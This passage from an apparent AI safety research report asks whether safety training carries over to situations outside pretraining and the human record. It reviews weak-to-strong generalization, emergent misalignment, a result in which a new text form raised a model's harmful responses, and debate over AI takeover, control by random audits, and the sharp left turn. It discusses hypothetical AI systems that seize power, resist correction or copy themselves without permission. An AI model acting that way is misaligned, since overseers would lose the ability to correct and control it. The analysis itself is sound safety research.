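Several of the experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues' models needed only the simplest problems in the rare setting before they could learn to solve much longer ones. The image model trained only on natural images still recognized 17.8% of renditions, far more than it would have by guessing among hundreds of categories. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so some of what the models learned from natural images helped them recognize renditions.

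This means fewer inputs count as uncovered. An input counts as covered if, during pretraining, the model learned the relevant concepts and how to recognize them in the new form, even if no text in the corpus resembles the input. That makes the missing premise plausible for many new combinations of familiar ideas, but it doesn't support the premise where the model lacks a concept or fails to recognize it.

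A model's ability to understand requests can also carry over to a new form of text when part of its safety training does not. Gemini 3 Flash evidently understood much of the artificial text, because it kept solving problems written in it, yet it refused harmful requests far less often. The size of the drop varied by model. In the same study, Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful responses rose only from 0% to 12%.

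*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a possible reason. The paper studies models that misbehave on a wide range of prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran each test prompt through the base model and measured how far the model's internal activity was from its average for the fine-tuning prompts. The greater this distance, the less fine-tuning affected the model's response to the prompt.

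The study examined training that makes models worse, and it measured distance from the fine-tuning data, not from the pretraining corpus. If safety training weakens with distance in the same way, a model could fully understand a request far from the fine-tuning data but still respond largely according to its pretraining prior. Researchers who defend the inference by appealing to shared concepts would have to show that the model both understands the new situation and refuses in it.

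## Whether any current result bears on unprecedented situations

Developers may eventually have to train AI systems to do work that no person can do or reliably judge. Researchers can't test that situation yet, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

### Pretraining leakage

The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small language model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels and measured how much of its ability this brought out:

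share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Researchers trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to safety training.

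Burns and colleagues think GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor because the labels only had to draw out what it had learned in pretraining. This limits what the experiment can show about superhuman systems, a problem they call pretraining leakage. People who could do these tasks wrote much of GPT-4's pretraining data, which very probably included simple science questions like those in one of the tests. A future system might acquire superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning, without training on examples of anyone using them. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to draw out, so their results may be too optimistic.

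As a partial answer, the researchers repeated the experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The researchers froze the DINO models, trained a simple final layer on 40,000 images labeled by AlexNet, and tested on 10,000 others.

| DINO model | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
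|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students classified objects better than their supervisor did, although their pretraining had included no classification task. So weak supervision can draw out an ability that a model never saw anyone use. But only the labels were missing from pretraining. DINO had learned from ImageNet, which was also the source of the test pictures, so it had seen many similar ones. The objects were also ordinary things that people had named long ago. The experiment kept answers from leaking into pretraining, but it didn't test the students on anything outside what pretraining covered, let alone outside the human record.

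The team got a less encouraging result when they fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000, which are hard for most players. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had without the fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Good supervision on easy cases didn't improve performance on hard ones, even though the models had seen chess games in pretraining.

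Pretraining can also make supervision less effective. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may be good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, mistakes included, and may learn to do that instead of the task. Ordinary pretraining would prepare a future system to imitate people, but it doesn't prepare GPT-4 to imitate small models, so the researchers simulated the problem by putting the weak model's answer in every prompt. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero with standard training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the added term.

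### Later work on leakage

Burns and colleagues called for a more systematic study of leakage. Later work has found that weak supervision depends heavily on pretraining.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the language experiment on 471 snapshots of two models, saved at different points in pretraining. The tasks were to predict which of two responses is more harmless or more helpful. The earliest snapshots, including roughly the first 15 of the 154 for Pythia-6.9B, did not outperform their supervisor. Later snapshots did, and accuracy then leveled off as pretraining continued.

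The paper also gives a mathematical account of why. Each input is a point x in a space with many dimensions, and the inputs vary most along one direction, v. Pretraining can find v without any labels. The right answer depends on a direction v*, which may be different. The overlap between the two is

ρ = |v · v*|.

The parameter ρ is 1 if pretraining found exactly what the task needs and 0 if what it found is irrelevant. In the simulations, the student outperformed its supervisor only when ρ was above a threshold. When ρ was 0, pretraining helped no more than starting from random parameters. This is a simplified model, and the researchers acknowledge other theoretical work in which a student can succeed without pretraining. But it supports the view that a model's success on tasks pretraining prepared it for is weak evidence about how it will do on tasks pretraining did not prepare it for.

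Yao and colleagues also found a way to predict how well real language models learn from weak labels. They trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from each snapshot's internal activity. The better the classifier worked, the better the snapshot later learned, and this relationship was strong for Pythia on the harmlessness data (R² of about 0.90). But the classifier needs correct labels, so researchers couldn't use this check on a question that nobody knows how to answer.

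*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that in a two-layer network, a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge from pretraining without destroying the network's other abilities. The proof assumes the network already has that knowledge. Neither paper separates leaked answers from general concepts, because an early snapshot was trained on less of both.

### The argument that the decisive shift differs in kind

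Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no experiment of this sort can settle whether superintelligent AI would be safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that such a system, if built with current methods, would kill everyone. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, distinguishes the period before AI could kill its makers or resist correction from the period after. In the second period, developers would have to rely on methods they could test only in the first.

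Testing an AI before it has a chance to seize power has been compared to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with a real army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would not, and a weapon described in a prompt differs from one the AI has built itself.

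They also point to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to approve an interstellar delivery because of that discrepancy would have been right, but scientists would have thought the refusal unreasonable after so many successful predictions.

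These are analogies, so their evidence doesn't come from tests on any of the three baselines. The argument also doesn't require the decisive situation to be outside the human record, which already includes stories about machines seizing power. But nobody has observed an AI that really had the opportunity to do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim that concerns the third baseline. They expect a superintelligent AI to "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would have more options than any earlier system. If some of those options depended on technology nobody had imagined, they would be outside the human record too.

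### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees about how much this shows. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he accepts that current training may produce strange motives. But he complains that pessimists count bad behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behavior as evidence that it is easier.

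Good behavior is evidence, but its strength depends on the baseline. Suppose someone gives equal probability to three hypotheses, and a model then behaves well on tests held out of its safety training but covered by its pretraining. The figures below are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Chance of these results if it is true | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe conduct carries over to all situations | 95% | 33.3% | 47.5% |
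| Safe conduct carries over only where pretraining covers the situation | 95% | 33.3% | 47.5% |
| Safe conduct appears only on prompts like the safety data | 10% | 33.3% | 5% |

The results are evidence for the first and most optimistic hypothesis, but only because they make the third less likely. More tests of the same kind could never raise the probability of the first above 50%, because the second predicts the same results. To tell those two apart, researchers would need tests that pretraining doesn't cover.

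Most of the good behavior Carlsmith has in mind seems to be of the covered kind. He even gives pretraining as one reason for hope, because models learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, and these concepts may come to shape their motives. Natural selection could not have used the concept of genetic fitness to shape early humans' motives, because they had no such concept. Pretraining is therefore a reason to expect safe conduct wherever the concepts models learn clearly apply, but it supports the second hypothesis as much as the first.

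Carlsmith also argues that safe conduct tolerates more error than many pessimists assume. He grants that a superintelligence that reshaped the world to fit slightly wrong values could produce something worthless. But he wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and a system could do this with imperfect concepts. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets a situation where the two concepts differ and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic.

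Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. A classifier can identify a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with a less exact concept of a cat than it would need to design the most catlike image possible. This mostly conceptual argument makes a good case that an AI's motives need not be perfect. His evidence is that image classifiers work reasonably well on new pictures, which in this report's terms usually means pictures held out from fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues' results on wildlife photographs show that such success can depend heavily on pretraining. Carlsmith himself says that the standard of reliability should be radically higher for an AI that might destroy the world.

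He also thinks the final shift could be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Developers could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, its dangerous opportunities would look like the tasks it was still training on. This plan would make the outcome depend less on generalization, but developers would have to reliably restrict the AI's options and judge its work.

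Even so, Carlsmith grants that nobody can safely test the decisive cases in advance. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". If an AI takes over, its developers can't correct the error and try again. Developers also can't test how an AI would behave in some harmless situations, such as one where someone really had cured cancer. As AI becomes more capable, fewer tests are safe to run. For example, just talking to a system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous.

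He doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. Both sides therefore accept that researchers can't run the decisive test, but they disagree about how much the decisive cases differ from the ones researchers can test.

### Systems that make their own discoveries

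Soares uses "sharp left turn" for a point where an AI's capabilities start to generalize very widely but its alignment does not. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, the researcher Steven Byrnes gives a reason why tests on present models might not show whether this will happen.

Byrnes identifies three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. He judged in early 2025 that publicly available models did not combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. A system that did would keep creating new options and concepts for itself, so its own discoveries would move it away from its training data.

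If he is right, tests on any of the three baselines wouldn't show whether a model's motives would survive years of revising its concepts. Researchers could describe a hundred situations outside the human record to a current model, but it would respond to each with roughly the concepts it had at the end of training.

Byrnes's evidence for expecting trouble comes from human history. He imagines a designer named Ev who gave early humans drives that suited the Africa of 100,000 years ago, such as a taste for sugar. If she returned today, she would find ice cream, contraception and video games. Human history is a real example of minds moving far beyond their own earlier record, but it is only one example, and people disagree about how it turned out. Byrnes cites writers who point out that humans are numerous and still mostly want children.

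Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing AI training with evolution. When a generation of animals dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and evolution keeps only slight changes in inherited traits. As Byrnes summarizes the objection, humans advanced suddenly once they could pass on ideas in bulk, and language models can already do that. Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, so he replaced it with Ev. But he thinks Pope gives too little weight to selecting ideas and building on them.

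The optimists he reviews argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Most people have no idea how to make a super-plague, but they already know they don't want one. An AI that has learned their preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody can do yet. This argument works well for new ways of doing familiar harm, but it doesn't help in cases like Armstrong's bears, where people have no settled preference for the AI to learn.

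The claim that present models can't settle the matter also depends on what present models can do, which changes quickly. Byrnes expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run. If it is, developers could study systems that have some of the three ingredients, and the results would be more informative than any available when he wrote.

### A result outside the human record

In the same essay, Byrnes noted that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. That remark is now out of date. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

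Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

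The proof is a very clear example of a result outside recorded human experience, since mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 160 years. But many books and web pages state the hypothesis and describe attempts to prove it, so a model can learn a great deal about the problem in pretraining. In an unprecedented moral situation, the question is missing from the record as well as the answer.

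It is harder to say whether the methods were new. Maier notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the code, without a conventional paper. The headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports checks on a far shorter version that still has 76,000 lines. Mathematicians have begun to explain the result to others. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a talk in Cambridge that nearly overfilled the lecture theater.

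Lean checks whether each step of a proof is valid, so it can't show whether the methods are original. Each step follows rules that people wrote down in advance, so any originality must lie in the definitions, the intermediate results and the way they fit together. If the proof mainly combines known techniques, it is like the decoder that talkie wrote from familiar parts, but on a much larger scale. If it depends on ideas that no mathematician had, it is stronger evidence that a model can go beyond the concepts in its training data. In both cases, the model helped produce a correct answer that no human had recorded.

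### What a proof checker supplies

Lean could confirm the result because its checks don't depend on similar earlier examples. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. He calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to check that the theorem stated in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, but this is much less work than checking the whole proof.

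The assumption of covariate shift holds in formal mathematics because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it resembles earlier proofs. Byrnes says that we have "infinite perfect judgment in formal math, but not in moral philosophy", and lists law, military strategy and running a business as other areas where we lack it.

Some safety rules are easy to check too. Software can count the requests an agent sends to an outside service, as in Shen's experiments, even if nobody has seen the agent's task before. Carlsmith's proposal benefits from this, because it is often easier to tell whether an AI has copied itself without permission than whether it has good values. But somebody has to choose the rule in advance, and an unprecedented action could be harmful without breaking it.

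Safety researchers therefore face two different obstacles, neither of which arises in formal mathematics.

| Situation | Can anyone grade the answer? | Can researchers run the test now? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of an open conjecture | yes, with a proof checker | yes |
| A moral question outside the human record | only the parts that resemble familiar cases | yes, by describing it to a model |
| A real opportunity for an AI to seize power | yes, because it should refuse | not safely |

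More thought about ethics might help with the moral question of how to judge the bears, and better simulations might make an AI's pretend opportunities to use power more like real ones, but neither would help with the other problem.

### Whether capability has outrun safety

Models have already gone beyond what humans have written, at least in mathematics, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This counts against assuming that a model trained mostly on human writing will stay within those limits, and so will rarely meet or create situations that its safety training and pretraining didn't prepare it for.

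The proof did not test conduct, so it doesn't show that safe conduct fails in unprecedented situations. A fair comparison would measure skill and conduct on the same unprecedented tasks. The nearest result so far is from an experiment by Li, Sovrano and colleagues, in which only the form of the text was new. Gemini 3 Flash kept most of its skill in this artificial form but gave many more harmful responses.

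Mathematical success is also easier to reach than safe conduct because it can come from a single good attempt. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. The checker will identify that proof, so the model can look brilliant despite failing nearly every time. But an AI can behave safely at nearly every opportunity and still be dangerous. If it has a 0.1% chance of doing something catastrophic at each opportunity, the chance that it never does so in 5,000 opportunities is only 0.7%.

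A proof checker also helps in training. Developers can reward a model for any valid proof, including proofs of theorems nobody has proved before, so they can keep training it beyond what humans have proved. For moral judgment they have to rely on people, who may have no settled view of a new situation. This is a reason to expect models' mathematical skill to extend further beyond human precedent than anyone can confirm their safe conduct does.

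For the same reason, success in mathematics is limited evidence of other skills. Seizing power would probably take business sense, strategy and persuasion, and no program can check those the way Lean checks a proof. People manage without such a program because they can often tell whether an idea makes sense before they test it. Byrnes expects future AI to develop this kind of judgment in every field, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence that an AI had done so, because Lean could check the proof line by line.
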